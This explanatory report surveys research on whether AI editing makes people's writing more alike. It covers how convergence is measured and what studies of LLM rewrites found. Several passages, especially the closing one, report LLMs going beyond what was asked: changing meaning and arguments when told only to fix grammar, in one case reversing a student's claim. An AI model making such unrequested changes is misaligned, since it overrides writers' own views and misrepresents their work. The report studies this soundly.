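# Does AI-Assisted Writing Make People's Style and Ideas More Alike?

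## What does it mean for writing to become more alike, and how is it measured?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce likely continuations, then tuned to follow instructions. People have used LLMs to correct, rewrite and extend their prose since the chatbot ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and researchers have asked whether this makes different people's writing more alike. They call this effect homogenization, which means that texts by different writers differ less from one another, whether or not the quality of each text changes.

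People often use AI to help them write. Writing accounted for 21.4% of requests to consumer versions of ChatGPT in September 2026, according to *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). This category includes editing or critiquing text the user supplies, personal messages, translation, summaries and fiction. The share has fallen since 2024, though the number of writing requests could still have risen. The underlying data, OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, exclude company accounts and so probably miss a lot of writing done at work.

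An invented example gives an idea of what the help does. Someone drafts this for a local newspaper:

> My gran's shop sold buttons. Just buttons. I hated going there on Saturdays. But I don't think the council should've knocked it down for a car park, because where do you go now when you've lost one button?

A request to improve the passage might bring back:

> My grandmother owned a small shop that specialized in buttons. Although Saturdays there were not always enjoyable, the experience demonstrated the value of local businesses. Replacing the shop with a parking lot offered practical benefits, yet it also represented a meaningful loss for the community.

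The wording has changed from "gran" to "grandmother" and from "car park" to "parking lot". The style has also changed, because the two-word fragment, the contractions and the closing question are gone. The passage has lost much of the writer's voice, meaning the habits of wording, rhythm and self-reference that let readers recognise a writer. These losses are typical. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had three LLMs rewrite 300 personal narratives, and all three cut contractions and first-person pronouns and used longer words.

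The ideas are different too. In the draft, the writer missed the shop because nobody now knows where to buy a single button, which is an odd, particular reason. The revision instead has a lesson about local businesses that the writer never drew. The stance, the position a text takes on a question (for, against or neutral), has shifted from opposing the demolition toward weighing its benefits and losses.

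Wording, style, ideas and stance can converge separately. Two columnists, for example, may write in a similar style and still disagree about a policy. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, define style as an individual's language habits, as distinct from register (what the situation calls for) and genre (what the format calls for). Wedding vows would resemble one another even if nobody used an LLM, because the occasion and format call for similar language.

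Homogenization requires that an LLM's changes make different drafts more alike, so a single revision cannot show it. If an LLM changed a hundred drafts in a hundred different directions, the group would be as varied as before, though every writer might have reason to complain.

The right comparison also depends on who writes first. In AI editing, a person writes a text and an LLM revises it, as with the button shop. The draft records what the writer meant to say, so a researcher can compare the two versions directly. In co-writing, a person writes while an LLM offers suggestions, continuations or passages. There is no unassisted draft, so the researcher needs a control group who wrote without help. In post-editing, an LLM writes a draft and a person revises it. The drafts already resemble one another, so the researcher measures how much less similar they become after people revise them. Results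 from one arrangement may not hold for another.

### Better texts, narrower group

Quality can be judged one text at a time, but the kind of diversity that matters for homogenization is a property of a collection. The same editing can therefore improve every text and make the collection less varied.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each describe a holiday using ten adjectives. Ana writes "nice" ten times, Ben writes "great" ten times and Chloe writes "lovely" ten times. An editor then replaces the adjectives in all three pieces with the same ten different words, such as "sunlit", "brisk" and "drowsy". Within-text diversity, which is how varied the words are inside a single text, rises from one distinct adjective per piece to ten. Between-writer diversity, which is how much the texts of different writers differ from one another, falls from complete to zero, because the three writers shared no adjectives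 before and share all of them now. A teacher who read only Ana's piece would correctly see an improvement, but could not tell that the three pieces had become more alike.

In van Nuenen's experiment, vocabulary became more varied within the rewritten stories, but the stories became more alike in style. Measuring only the variety of words within each text would have shown a gain in diversity.

If an editor moves every text a fraction *f* of the way toward the same target on some scale, the gap between any two texts shrinks to (1 − *f*) of its former size, and the variance of the group shrinks to (1 − *f*)² of its former value. For example, moving every text halfway leaves half of each difference and a quarter of the variance. If the target is a good one, this movement raises average quality while reducing variety.

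Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, found that AI revision brought student essays' scores closer together on cohesion, the quality of the logical links within and between paragraphs. They had GPT-5-mini improve 1,375 essays and a larger model, GPT-5, score them before and after. Mean quality rose from 2.69 to 4.55 on a six-point scale. The researchers also divided the essays into thirds by their original cohesion scores. These thirds averaged 2.09, 2.92 and 3.49 out of 5 before revision, and 4.07, 4.09 and 4.12 after. The gap between the top and bottom thirds shrank from 1.40 points to 0.05.

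It is hard to call that simply a loss, because the weakest essays gained nearly two points and shared conventions help readers, as Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) acknowledge in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*. The same revisions also raised by about 30% the variance of the score for how many viewpoints an essay included. A group of texts can therefore become more alike on one dimension and less alike on another, which a single overall verdict would hide.

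### Counting words

The most direct way to compare two writers is to count the words they use or the choices they make between phrasings. These counts give each writer a frequency distribution, which lists the share of words or choices that falls on each option. Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. It is 0 when they are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 bit when they have no options in common.

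Take two writers who must choose between "but" and "however". The first uses "but" 80% of the time and "however" 20%, or (0.8, 0.2). The second has the opposite habit, (0.2, 0.8). The calculation starts by averaging the two into a mixture, here (0.5, 0.5). It then asks how far each writer lies from that mixture. For each option, one multiplies the writer's rate by the logarithm of that rate divided by the mixture's rate, and adds up the results. For the first writer:

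0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 0.542 − 0.264 = 0.278

The second writer's rates are the same two numbers reversed and give the same result, so the average of the two, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is about 0.278 bits. The divergence shrinks faster than the gap between the writers' rates. If the rates moved to (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), the gap would fall to a third of its original size, but the divergence would fall to about 0.029 bits, roughly a tenth.

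The sum above uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare each writer with the mixture. If it compared the two writers directly, the divergence would be infinite whenever the first used a word that the second never did, and it would also depend on which writer came first. Comparing each writer with the mixture, which contains every word that either uses, avoids both problems.

Thejaswi and colleagues average the divergence between every pair of writers in a population. A fall in this average is homogenization in the strict sense. The distributions they compare can cover constructions and discourse markers as well as words.

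*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula differently, comparing the word counts of a draft with those of its revision to measure how far the text has moved. A large distance alone doesn't show convergence, because the texts could have moved in different directions. Showing convergence also requires a measure of where the revised texts end up relative to one another.

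Word counts are transparent, because anyone can check which words produced a result, but they are affected by topic and length as well as style. An essay about cars and an essay about schools will use different words whoever wrote them. Two short texts by the same person will also differ, because short texts have few words in common beyond the most common ones. Stylometry, the statistical study of style, is often used to identify authors. It traditionally reduces the effect of topic by counting function words such as "the", "of" and "but", which people use whatever they are writing about.

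### The spread of a score

Another approach is to score each text on some feature, such as average sentence length, and check whether the scores have moved closer together. Suppose three writers average 10, 20 and 30 words per sentence before editing, and 18, 20 and 22 after. The range has shrunk from 20 words to 4, but the mean is still 20, so comparing the means would show no effect.

Levene's test is the standard way to check whether such a collapse is larger than chance would produce. It replaces each score with its distance from the centre of its group, then tests whether the average distance is smaller in one group than in the other. In the example, the distances are 10, 0 and 10 before editing and 2, 0 and 2 after it, though a real test would need far more than three texts. Inoshita and colleagues use a variant called the Brown-Forsythe test, which measures distance from the median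 and so is less affected by a few extreme texts. They also report the ratio of the variance before revision to the variance after it, which was 4.6 for cohesion.

Researchers can run the test on as many features as they can score, and testing several protects against a result that depends on one lucky choice of feature. Inoshita and colleagues tested five. After a plain request to improve the essay, the scores moved closer together on three features and spread out on the other two.

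When an editor removes nearly all contractions, the variance of the contraction rate has to fall, because rates close to zero have little room to differ. This is real convergence, but it follows from the fall in the average and should not count as a second finding. Text length also affects the results. The share of distinct words drops as a text grows, because writers repeat more of the words they have already used. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) explains that most measures of vocabulary therefore try to compensate for length. Van Nuenen's set of 13 style markers includes two that vary less with length than a plain count does. Yule's K is based on how often two words drawn at random from a text are the same, and MTLD is based on how long a stretch of text can run before repetition sets in. Length is seldom constant in these studies. In the study by Inoshita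 and colleagues, a prompt asking for a stronger argument produced essays averaging 5,111 characters, compared with 3,173 for the originals.

### Embeddings

Counting shared words misses paraphrases such as "the shop closed" and "the store shut down", which mean the same thing but share only the word "the". Much of the research on homogenization therefore relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers, often several hundred long, that represent texts. The program that produces them, called an encoder, places similar texts close together. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two embeddings match, with a score of 1 meaning that they point in the same direction.

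Researchers get one number for a group by computing the cosine similarity of every pair of texts (4,950 pairs for a hundred essays) and averaging the results. They can also score each text by its average similarity to all the others, which lets them treat each participant as one observation. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) uses this second method with a suite of embedding and word-sequence measures fixed in advance, on the view that no single measure captures diversity.

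The average cosine takes little compute and works on millions of documents, but it is easy to misread because it can rise simply when texts are longer. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) took 20,000 Reddit comments and cut each one to its first 150 words, then to 80, 40, 20 and 10, keeping authors and topics the same. Under DeBERTa, a general-purpose encoder not trained to compare sentences, average similarity was 0.968 at 150 words and 0.904 at 10.

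An earlier paper by Liu prompted this experiment. It found that conservative users' comments became unexpectedly similar after December 2022, just as ChatGPT arrived. Those users' comments had been getting shorter, from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then the decline stopped. Similarity had been falling along with length, so when length levelled off, similarity appeared to break from its trend. To test this explanation, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, which preserved nothing of the original but its length. The replacement data reproduced 81% of the supposed difference between conservatives and liberals, which is persuasive evidence that comment length accounts for most of it.

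Similarity scores also depend on the encoder. Random pairs of Reddit comments had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 under DeBERTa, 0.52 under BGE and 0.11 under mpnet. A score of 0.6 would therefore be very low under DeBERTa and very high under mpnet, so it means little without the encoder's average for random pairs. Training an encoder for sentence similarity doesn't always remove the effect of text length. BGE and mpnet were both trained this way, but BGE's average rose from 0.45 to 0.61 as the comments grew from 10 words to 150, while mpnet's barely changed.

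Topic is harder to account for. When Liu and Shu examined 30 political events chosen in advance, comments became more alike in the week of the event and the week after, then less alike again. This happened because people were discussing the same news, not because they had begun to sound like one another, and comments within a single thread became no more similar. Any study that compares forums before and after 2022 has to separate the effect of ChatGPT's arrival from changes in what people were discussing.

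Experiments that randomly assign people to write with or without AI, on the same task in the same week, avoid most of the problems caused by differences in topic and changes over time. Liu and Shu re-analysed the stories from one such experiment, which Doshi and Hauser published in 2024. Stories by writers who had seen an AI idea were more alike under all three encoders, by 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations. Those stories were also 10–17% longer, and controlling for length under DeBERTa reduced the effect to 0.21 (p = 0.06).

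Researchers often adjust embeddings by subtracting the average embedding from every text and rescaling what remains to a standard length. On these stories, the adjustment caused a worse problem than the one it was meant to fix, because it reversed the result under every encoder. The AI-assisted stories were so close to the average that little remained of them after the subtraction, and rescaling amplified that remainder into noise.

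Liu and Shu also rated 31 studies for their exposure to such artifacts. None of the 14 that compared groups at one point in time using sentence encoders or commercial embedding services looked exposed, but half of the 12 that followed texts over time did. The ratings are the researchers' own judgment, but the pattern makes sense, and it means that claims about trends in published text need more scrutiny for these artifacts than claims from experiments.

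Plots of embeddings need to be read with caution because they flatten several hundred dimensions to two, with each text drawn as a dot. Abdulhai and colleagues use two methods to do this. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the texts vary most and keeps the top two. In Liu and Shu's Reddit data, the top direction held only 3–4% of the variance under the sentence encoders, so a two-dimensional plot of those comments would show at most 8%. Plots of essays on a single topic may show more, but readers cannot tell unless the caption gives the share. The other method, t-SNE, tries to keep near neighbours near but distorts most other distances, so a tight cluster in the plot may not be tight in the full space. Such plots can suggest that edited texts have moved closer together, but establishing this requires computing distances in all the dimensions.

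### Style without topic

An ordinary embedding places two essays about self-driving cars close together even if their authors write very differently. To study voice, researchers use style embeddings, which are designed to group texts by style instead. Training on texts with known authors adjusts the encoder to place texts by the same person close together and texts by different people far apart, even when the subject changes. The encoder should then retain whatever distinguishes one writer from another.

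Baumler and colleagues use an encoder of this type called LUAR in a study of 81 people who wrote texts such as vows and apologies. They chose it because it was the best at matching their participants' unassisted texts to the right author, a sensible test that many studies omit. They can use LUAR to measure how close a person's post-edited text is to that person's unassisted writing. They can also average the similarity between different people's texts to measure homogeneity, where a value near 1 would mean that everyone writes in about the same style.

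Style encoders are trained on text by human authors, so one that separates people well might miss the ways in which AI-written texts differ from one another and make them look more uniform than they are. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), a study of fiction written by LLMs, found a loss of variety with a style encoder, then repeated the analysis on features that need no encoder, including the rate of commas, average word length and the amount of dialogue. Variance across stories was still only 0.73 times the human level. Agreement between a learned measure and a simple one is much better evidence than either alone, since they are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

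### Judging ideas and stance

Comparing the ideas and stance of essays requires reading them, because counting features such as commas can't show whether two essays make the same argument. Researchers increasingly use an LLM to do this reading. Abdulhai and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4o classify essays on whether money leads to happiness as for, against or neutral. The researcher then compares the share of essays in each category rather than the average stance, because a group split evenly between for and against has the same average as a group in which everyone is neutral, even though the first is as divided as possible and the second is unanimous.

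Human readers can do this work, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. LLM judges are fast and fairly consistent. When Inoshita and colleagues had GPT-5 score each essay three times, the scores varied little between runs. But a biased judge can make the same mistake every time. Earlier research reviewed by Inoshita and colleagues found that LLM judges tend to favour longer answers and text that resembles their own output. In their own study, Inoshita and colleagues used OpenAI models as both the editor and the judge.

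Their defence is that they compare variances, which a uniform bonus for AI-revised essays would not change. That is correct, but GPT-5 could also shrink the variance without a uniform bonus. If it gives about 4 out of 5 for cohesion to anything with smooth connectives, the scores will bunch around 4 however much the underlying arguments differ. Their validation covered the stability of the scores and differences between the two essay topics. Having human readers score a sample of the same essays would show how much of the bunching comes from the essays and how much from GPT-5.

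## What does AI editing do to a writer's style?

Comparing people's drafts with an LLM's revisions of them holds the author and topic constant, so any differences in style come from the editing. Van Nuenen's experiment with 300 personal stories is the most detailed of these comparisons.

The stories averaged 244 words and came from sources including Reddit posts, written recollections and transcripts of people talking about their lives. In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three prompts, producing 2,700 rewrites. One prompt asked the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning, another asked only for a rewrite, and the third asked for an improvement that kept "the author's voice and emotional tone".

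When asked to improve the stories, all three models moved each of the 13 markers of style in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%. Commas rose by 67%, from about 8 per story to 13, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Words became 8.5% longer. Lexical diversity within each story, measured by MTLD, rose by 53%. Asking only for a rewrite, without the word "improve", made almost no difference.

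The markers overlap, so a result of thirteen out of thirteen is weaker evidence than it sounds. Four of them, for example, measure variety in vocabulary or spelling patterns. The models also changed a feature outside the set in opposite directions. GPT-5.4 and Gemini merged sentences, leaving four or five fewer per story, while Claude split them, leaving nine more.

The models differed in how much they changed a writer's style. Van Nuenen reports each change as Cohen's d, the size of the change in standard deviations, which measure how much scores typically vary. With a d of 1, the average rewrite scores beyond about 84% of the originals. Averaged over the 13 markers, d was 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini, so Gemini's changes were more than twice as large as GPT-5.4's.

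### One story before and after

In one story, a school-leaver describes a recent break-up in a single run-on sentence that goes from the phone call, through the argument the couple kept having, to "I'm absolutely broken". GPT-5.4 split it into three sentences, the last beginning "Even so, I am absolutely broken". It also changed "I can't stop crying", at the end of the story, to "I cannot stop crying".

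GPT-5.4 also corrected the tense when the writer called the boyfriend "the main person I talk to everyday", changing it to "talked to every day". The past tense is right because the relationship is over, but the present tense may have shown a reader that the writer wasn't used to that yet.

Many teachers would make the same corrections, and the revised story is easier to follow. Van Nuenen also chose the published examples because they show large changes, so a typical rewrite would change less. The experiment had no human editors, so it can't show how much of the change is specific to LLMs. Abdulhai and colleagues compared LLM edits of 86 student essays with the students' own revisions, and found that the LLM versions were far from both those revisions and the original drafts.

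Narrators in the rewritten stories also more often looked back on an experience and named its meaning, and less often recounted what happened and why. Phrases of hindsight such as "looking back" became more common (d = 0.49), as did abstract nouns such as "realization" (d = 0.58). Clauses about doing or seeing something became rarer (d = −0.31), as did words such as "because" (d = −0.47).

### A large shift and a smaller narrowing

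Moving every story in the same direction does not by itself make the stories more alike. If three writers average 10, 20 and 30 words per sentence and an editor adds 10 to each average, they end up at 20, 30 and 40, just as far apart as before.

Van Nuenen therefore also compared the variance of 58 features before and after editing. Claude reduced it on 78% of the features, Gemini on 74% and GPT-5.4 on 60%. Variance would fall on about half the features even if editing had no overall effect on it, so GPT-5.4's 60% is weak evidence on its own. Claude's median reduction was 26%, which corresponds to shrinking the gaps between texts by about 14%. Across all the features together, Claude's rewrites were on average 9% closer to the centre of the group than the originals were. This convergence is real but modest compared with the size of the shift.

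Van Nuenen also tested whether rewrites could still be traced to their sources. Each rewrite was matched to the most similar of the 300 originals, judged mainly by patterns of letters. Guessing would pick the right original 0.3% of the time. The matches were correct for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's.

Those low rates are striking, but they are poor evidence of homogenization. In the example of the three writers, the first writer's revised average of 20 exactly matches the second writer's original, and the second writer's 30 matches the third's. The test would trace only one rewrite in three correctly, even though the writers still differ as much as they ever did. The results for the three models suggest that something similar happened here:

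| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift in style, asked to improve (d) | 0.60 | 1.29 | 1.45 |
| Average shift in style, asked to keep the voice (d) | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Fall in spread, asked to improve (d) | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Fall in spread, asked to keep the voice (d) | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Rewrites traced to their source, asked to improve | 14.3% | 1.7% | 1.0% |

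GPT-5.4 and Gemini reduced the differences between writers by the same amount, yet GPT-5.4's rewrites were 14 times easier to trace to their original authors. The table fits better with Claude and Gemini moving texts further from the originals than with van Nuenen's explanation, that they compress texts more strongly toward a common profile. Either would make authors harder to identify, but moving texts further from the originals doesn't necessarily make writers more alike.

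Van Nuenen's perplexity results point more clearly toward a common style. Perplexity is low when a language model gives a high probability to the words that actually come next. Measured with GPT-2, a small, older model, average perplexity fell from 22.8 to 17.7 in GPT-5.4's rewrites, 20.7 in Claude's and 21.8 in Gemini's. So the rewrites used a wider range of words within each story, but in more predictable ways.

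### Asking the model to keep the author's voice

In van Nuenen's experiment, asking the model to keep the author's voice cut the average effect by 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76, but the change was still fairly large.

Some effects shrank much more than others. Those on word length and emotion words fell by about 55%, while those on first-person pronouns and the share of function words fell by only 10–15%. Lexical diversity still rose by 35%. Among the changes in how narrators placed themselves, the loss of clauses about doing and seeing almost disappeared, but the drop in words such as "because" stayed nearly as large.

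Van Nuenen interprets this to mean that the instruction is better at limiting what models add than at preventing them from removing features. Pronouns and function words fit that interpretation, but contractions don't, because models had been removing them and the average effect on them under this prompt was close to zero. A more likely explanation may be that models preserve the features people commonly associate with an informal voice, such as "can't" and "I'm", but not those that few readers notice.

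The instruction also didn't stop the stories from becoming more alike. The spread of GPT-5.4's rewrites fell by as much as it had under the plain request, and Gemini's fell slightly more. Claude's fell more sharply, with variance falling on 95% of the features, compared with 78% under the plain request, and the average distance from the centre of the group falling by 16%, compared with 9%.

One of Claude's rewrites suggests a possible explanation. In the original, the narrator notices that a stranger on a chat server has taken a self-loathing username, and messages them to ask if they are okay. Claude, asked to preserve the voice, added "Something inside me shifted" and, a little later, "Maybe especially strangers." It kept the contractions but added a confessional, literary manner that the writer never used. If the word "voice" leads Claude to add this manner each time, asking it to preserve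 a writer's voice would make different writers sound more alike. Van Nuenen did not test this, and one example is not enough to confirm it.

### Other models and other kinds of writing

AI editing may change personal stories more than other writing because they are often informal. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) tested both 1,000 stories from Reddit and 1,000 abstracts from the preprint archive arXiv, all from before ChatGPT. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version in August 2026, but the study used GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B, which are much older than van Nuenen's models.

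The researchers gave each text a complexity score, the average of five features that include the share of distinct words and the distance between grammatically linked words. They then used Levene's test to check whether the variance of the scores had changed. Their summary reports significant falls of 21–50%. The changes for the two main prompts, worked out from the published variances, were:

| Model and prompt | arXiv abstracts | Reddit stories |
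|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% (not significant) |
| Gemini Pro, grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3, rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3, grammar | +23% (not significant) | −24% |

Variance fell in 11 of the 12 cases, and significantly in 10. The fall was not significant when Gemini rephrased the Reddit stories (p = .145). Variance rose when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts. That rise was just short of significance on Levene's test (p = .066), but the researchers' 95% confidence interval excludes zero change. The headline range is also slightly inaccurate, because Gemini's grammar edits of the abstracts reduced variance significantly, but by only 18%.

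Most of the significant p-values lie between .01 and .05, so no single case is strong evidence. The Reddit result is the best supported. Sourati and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 ten more prompts, such as requests for clarity, fluency or plain language, and the variance of the Reddit stories fell significantly with all ten.

The effect was less consistent in other kinds of writing. Sourati and colleagues had picked Reddit and arXiv because their analysis of published writing had found the strongest links with AI use there. In their supplement, they repeat the test on student essays, Facebook posts, speeches in the US Congress and written reactions to news stories. Across the three models and two main prompts, variance fell significantly in 13 of these 24 cases. It did so in all six cases for the speeches, by as much as 58%, and in none of the six for the reactions, where a sample of only 57 writers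 left little chance of detecting an effect. GPT-3.5 left the variance of the student essays almost unchanged. The researchers call the effect a systematic property of LLM rewriting, which is too strong for results this uneven.

The complexity score includes the share of distinct words without adjusting for text length. If a model makes texts more similar in length, their scores will also become more similar, even if nothing else about their style has converged.

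### Rephrasing tools and shared vocabulary

People used software to rephrase their sentences before chatbots existed, and many still do. In *Quantifying the Risks of LLM- and Tool-assisted Rephrasing to Linguistic Diversity*, Wang and Spitz (2025) compared four writing tools (Grammarly, Wordtune, QuillBot and Rephrase) with six LLMs. They used 819 paragraphs from eight kinds of writing, including news, speeches, academic papers and instruction manuals, most of it from before 2010. They measured vocabulary by counting the distinct words in the whole collection before and after rephrasing.

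The tools reduced the vocabulary by 2.5% on average and the LLMs by 10%, but the LLMs varied widely. Three open-weight models (models that anyone can download), Aya-23, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, cut it by 18–29%. GPT-4o mini cut it by only 2.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 increased it by nearly 5%. The two open-weight models whose sizes the researchers give are also small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Shortening explains some of the loss too, since a shorter collection contains fewer distinct words. Aya-23, for example, made the paragraphs about 25% shorter.

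AI editing can expand the vocabulary of some kinds of writing while making the vocabularies of different kinds more alike. GPT-4o mini raised the number of distinct words by 9% in speeches, 9% in interview transcripts and 5% in social media posts, and it lowered the number by no more than 1.8% in any kind of writing. Yet the number for the whole collection fell by 2.4%, which is possible only if the different kinds of writing came to share more of their words. The same thing happened with QuillBot, which does not look like a chatbot to its users. Wang and Spitz see a similar pattern in the commercial LLMs and conclude that these models pull text toward a vocabulary of their own.

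Grammarly barely had this effect. Paragraphs edited with it kept most of their original words, with a vocabulary overlap of 0.90 (1 means identical), while QuillBot, Rephrase and most of the LLMs scored below 0.6. Wang and Spitz accepted every suggestion, so the overlap was high because Grammarly proposed only small changes, not because a user rejected some of them.

### When the edits are lighter

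The largest experiment on editing found much less sign of a common AI style. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) analysed 273,420 edits of about 1,000 texts, ranging from Wikipedia articles to Reddit stories. Three open-weight models made the edits, following 31 prompts on matters such as grammar, tone and concision.

Shan and colleagues found that text an LLM writes from scratch has a much higher share of distinct words than human writing, by about two standard deviations, and uses those words more evenly. When an LLM edited human writing, the share of distinct words rose only a little (d = 0.24), and the evenness fell (d = −0.28). This suggests that editing does not simply make human writing more like AI writing.

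The models also differed from one another, with only GPT-OSS-120B making word use more even. The most consistent change Shan and colleagues found seems to contradict van Nuenen's results. Their models lowered the share of content words such as nouns and verbs, while van Nuenen's lowered the share of function words such as "the" and "of". Some of the conflict may come from how the studies count. Shan and colleagues include punctuation marks in the total, so adding commas lowers the share of content words even if none are deleted. The difference in genre may also matter, but nobody has tested either explanation.

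A program that used 14 features of style scored 0.98 at telling edited texts from ones an LLM had written outright, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored lower, at 0.80, when telling edited texts from the human originals. A detector that used the full text scored 0.97 on that second task, so the edits also left traces that the 14 features didn't capture.

Differences in the instructions probably explain much of the contrast with van Nuenen's results. Shan and colleagues told their models to aim to change 30%, 50% or 70% of a text, whereas van Nuenen did not restrict how much the models could change. Edited texts became easier to recognise as the amount of editing rose. Shan and colleagues also compared averages and did not test whether the edited texts had become more alike. Their results are good evidence against a single AI editing style, but they don't show whether each AI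 editor reduces the differences between the writers who use it.

### How writers use the edits

In all of these experiments, the AI edits every text and nobody rejects a revision. Real writers can reject a revision, keep one sentence of it, or ask for another.

AI editing that would make a group's writing more alike if everyone used it can make the writing more varied if only some people do. Suppose that editing shifts some feature of style by one standard deviation and cuts its variance by 26%. If half the group accepts the edits, the edited and unedited writing form two clusters, and the group's overall variance is 12% higher than before. With these numbers, the group becomes more alike only once about three-quarters of its members accept. An experiment that edits everything therefore shows the effect of universal use, and the effect of partial use may even be the opposite.

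*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions. An LLM then wrote its own version from the person's paragraph, their bullet points or only their rating of how much they agreed. Participants could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time, and usually only slightly. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases and preferred their own in 16%. People might take more care over a letter to a friend than over a study task on a topic they had not chosen. Still, the results suggest that it is less unrealistic than it first seems to assume people accept AI text unchanged.

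Studies of co-writing also suggest that people seldom reject text because it doesn't sound like them. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants often accepted a suggestion as long as it didn't contradict what they thought, whether or not it matched their voice. Participants in *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) took around 28–30% of their final drafts from the AI. They took about five percentage points more when the suggestions imitated their style, so some writers seem to care whether the text sounds like them.

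Many commercial tools let the writer choose from a list of proposed changes, which should give the writer more control. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) copied this design, showing students eight suggestions at once and letting them pick. But the LLM then reprocessed the whole draft to apply the chosen changes, so the students had approved the suggestions but not the exact wording.

Writers can also revise the AI-edited text themselves, which restores some of their style. Baumler and colleagues found that people's changes to LLM drafts were distinctive enough to make the texts noticeably more varied. Because an LLM had written those drafts, the writers had more to change than someone revising an AI edit of their own work. Their revised texts still resembled one another more than they resembled the same people's unassisted writing.

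## Does AI editing change what a text says?

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that LLMs change the meaning of people's writing even when asked only to fix grammar. Sourati and colleagues, as well as van Nuenen, conclude from their own experiments that LLM rewriting preserves the meaning. The disagreement matters for homogenization because, if LLMs push essays toward the same position, a group's opinions will look more alike on paper regardless of what its members think.

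### The essays on self-driving cars

Abdulhai and colleagues used essays that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student argued for or against self-driving cars in an opinion piece for a local newspaper. An expert commented on everything from word choice to claims and evidence, and the student then revised the draft. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three smaller, cheaper models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The students' own revisions give an idea of how much change the comments called for.

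The models received five instructions: revise the essay, revise it for grammar, expand it, complete it as if it were only a first paragraph, and make a "minimal" edit. The paper describes the minimal edit as making only necessary corrections, but the prompt told the model to "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". A model could replace every sentence and still follow that instruction, so the large changes made under this prompt are poor evidence about what happens when a writer asks for only necessary corrections.

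The researchers plotted the embeddings of the drafts and revisions on a two-dimensional map. The students' own revisions moved their essays a short way in many directions, while the LLMs' revisions moved them further, mostly in one direction, into a part of the map that held none of the students' essays. This happened with all three models and with two encoders. For general revisions, GPT-5 mini moved the essays furthest and Claude Haiku moved them least.

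The maps come from principal component analysis, which is likely to keep a shift that dozens of revisions share. The shift may therefore look more prominent on the map than it is in the full embeddings, but it is real, and the words used also changed a lot. In general revisions, Claude Haiku's versions had an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.476 from the drafts, compared with about 0.2 to 0.3 for the students' own revisions. Many of GPT-5 mini's versions exceeded 0.7.

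The results for the narrower instructions depend heavily on whether the model also received the expert's comments:

| Average divergence from the draft | Claude Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, without the comments | 0.189 | 0.252 | 0.284 |
| Grammar, with the comments | 0.320 | 0.375 | 0.479 |
| "Minimal", with the comments | 0.570 | 0.576 | 0.616 |

Grammar edits made without the comments changed the vocabulary about as much as the students' own revisions did. They moved the essays only about a third as far on the map as grammar edits made with the comments. This is probably because many comments were requests for better claims or more evidence, which conflicted with the request to fix the grammar.

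Abdulhai and colleagues write on their project page that LLMs shift meaning more than human editors do, "even when prompted only to introduce grammar edits". The evidence for this claim is much weaker when the prompt asks for nothing but grammar edits. Still, a grammar check should need far fewer new words than the students needed to revise their arguments, and a divergence of 0.19 to 0.28 suggests that the models did more than correct mistakes.

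General revisions also cut pronouns by 40–60%, and "minimal" ones by 31–56%. The students' revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The loss of pronouns may be partly stylistic, but in an opinion piece it can also mean that evidence was removed. A student who argues from a friend's accident needs "she" and "we" to tell the story. A version that replaces the story with a crash statistic supports the same conclusion with a different argument.

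Emotional language increased too. In general revisions, positive words rose by 37–54% and negative words by 24–38%. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that LLMs present arguments more optimistically, but the rise in both kinds of words could equally reflect a more emphatic style.

### What happened to the arguments

The clearest example of a changed meaning comes from a grammar edit by Claude Haiku. A student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. The edit reversed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America is not ready, so the new paragraph makes little sense. It also dropped "perhaps" and added "until we can implement them efficiently".

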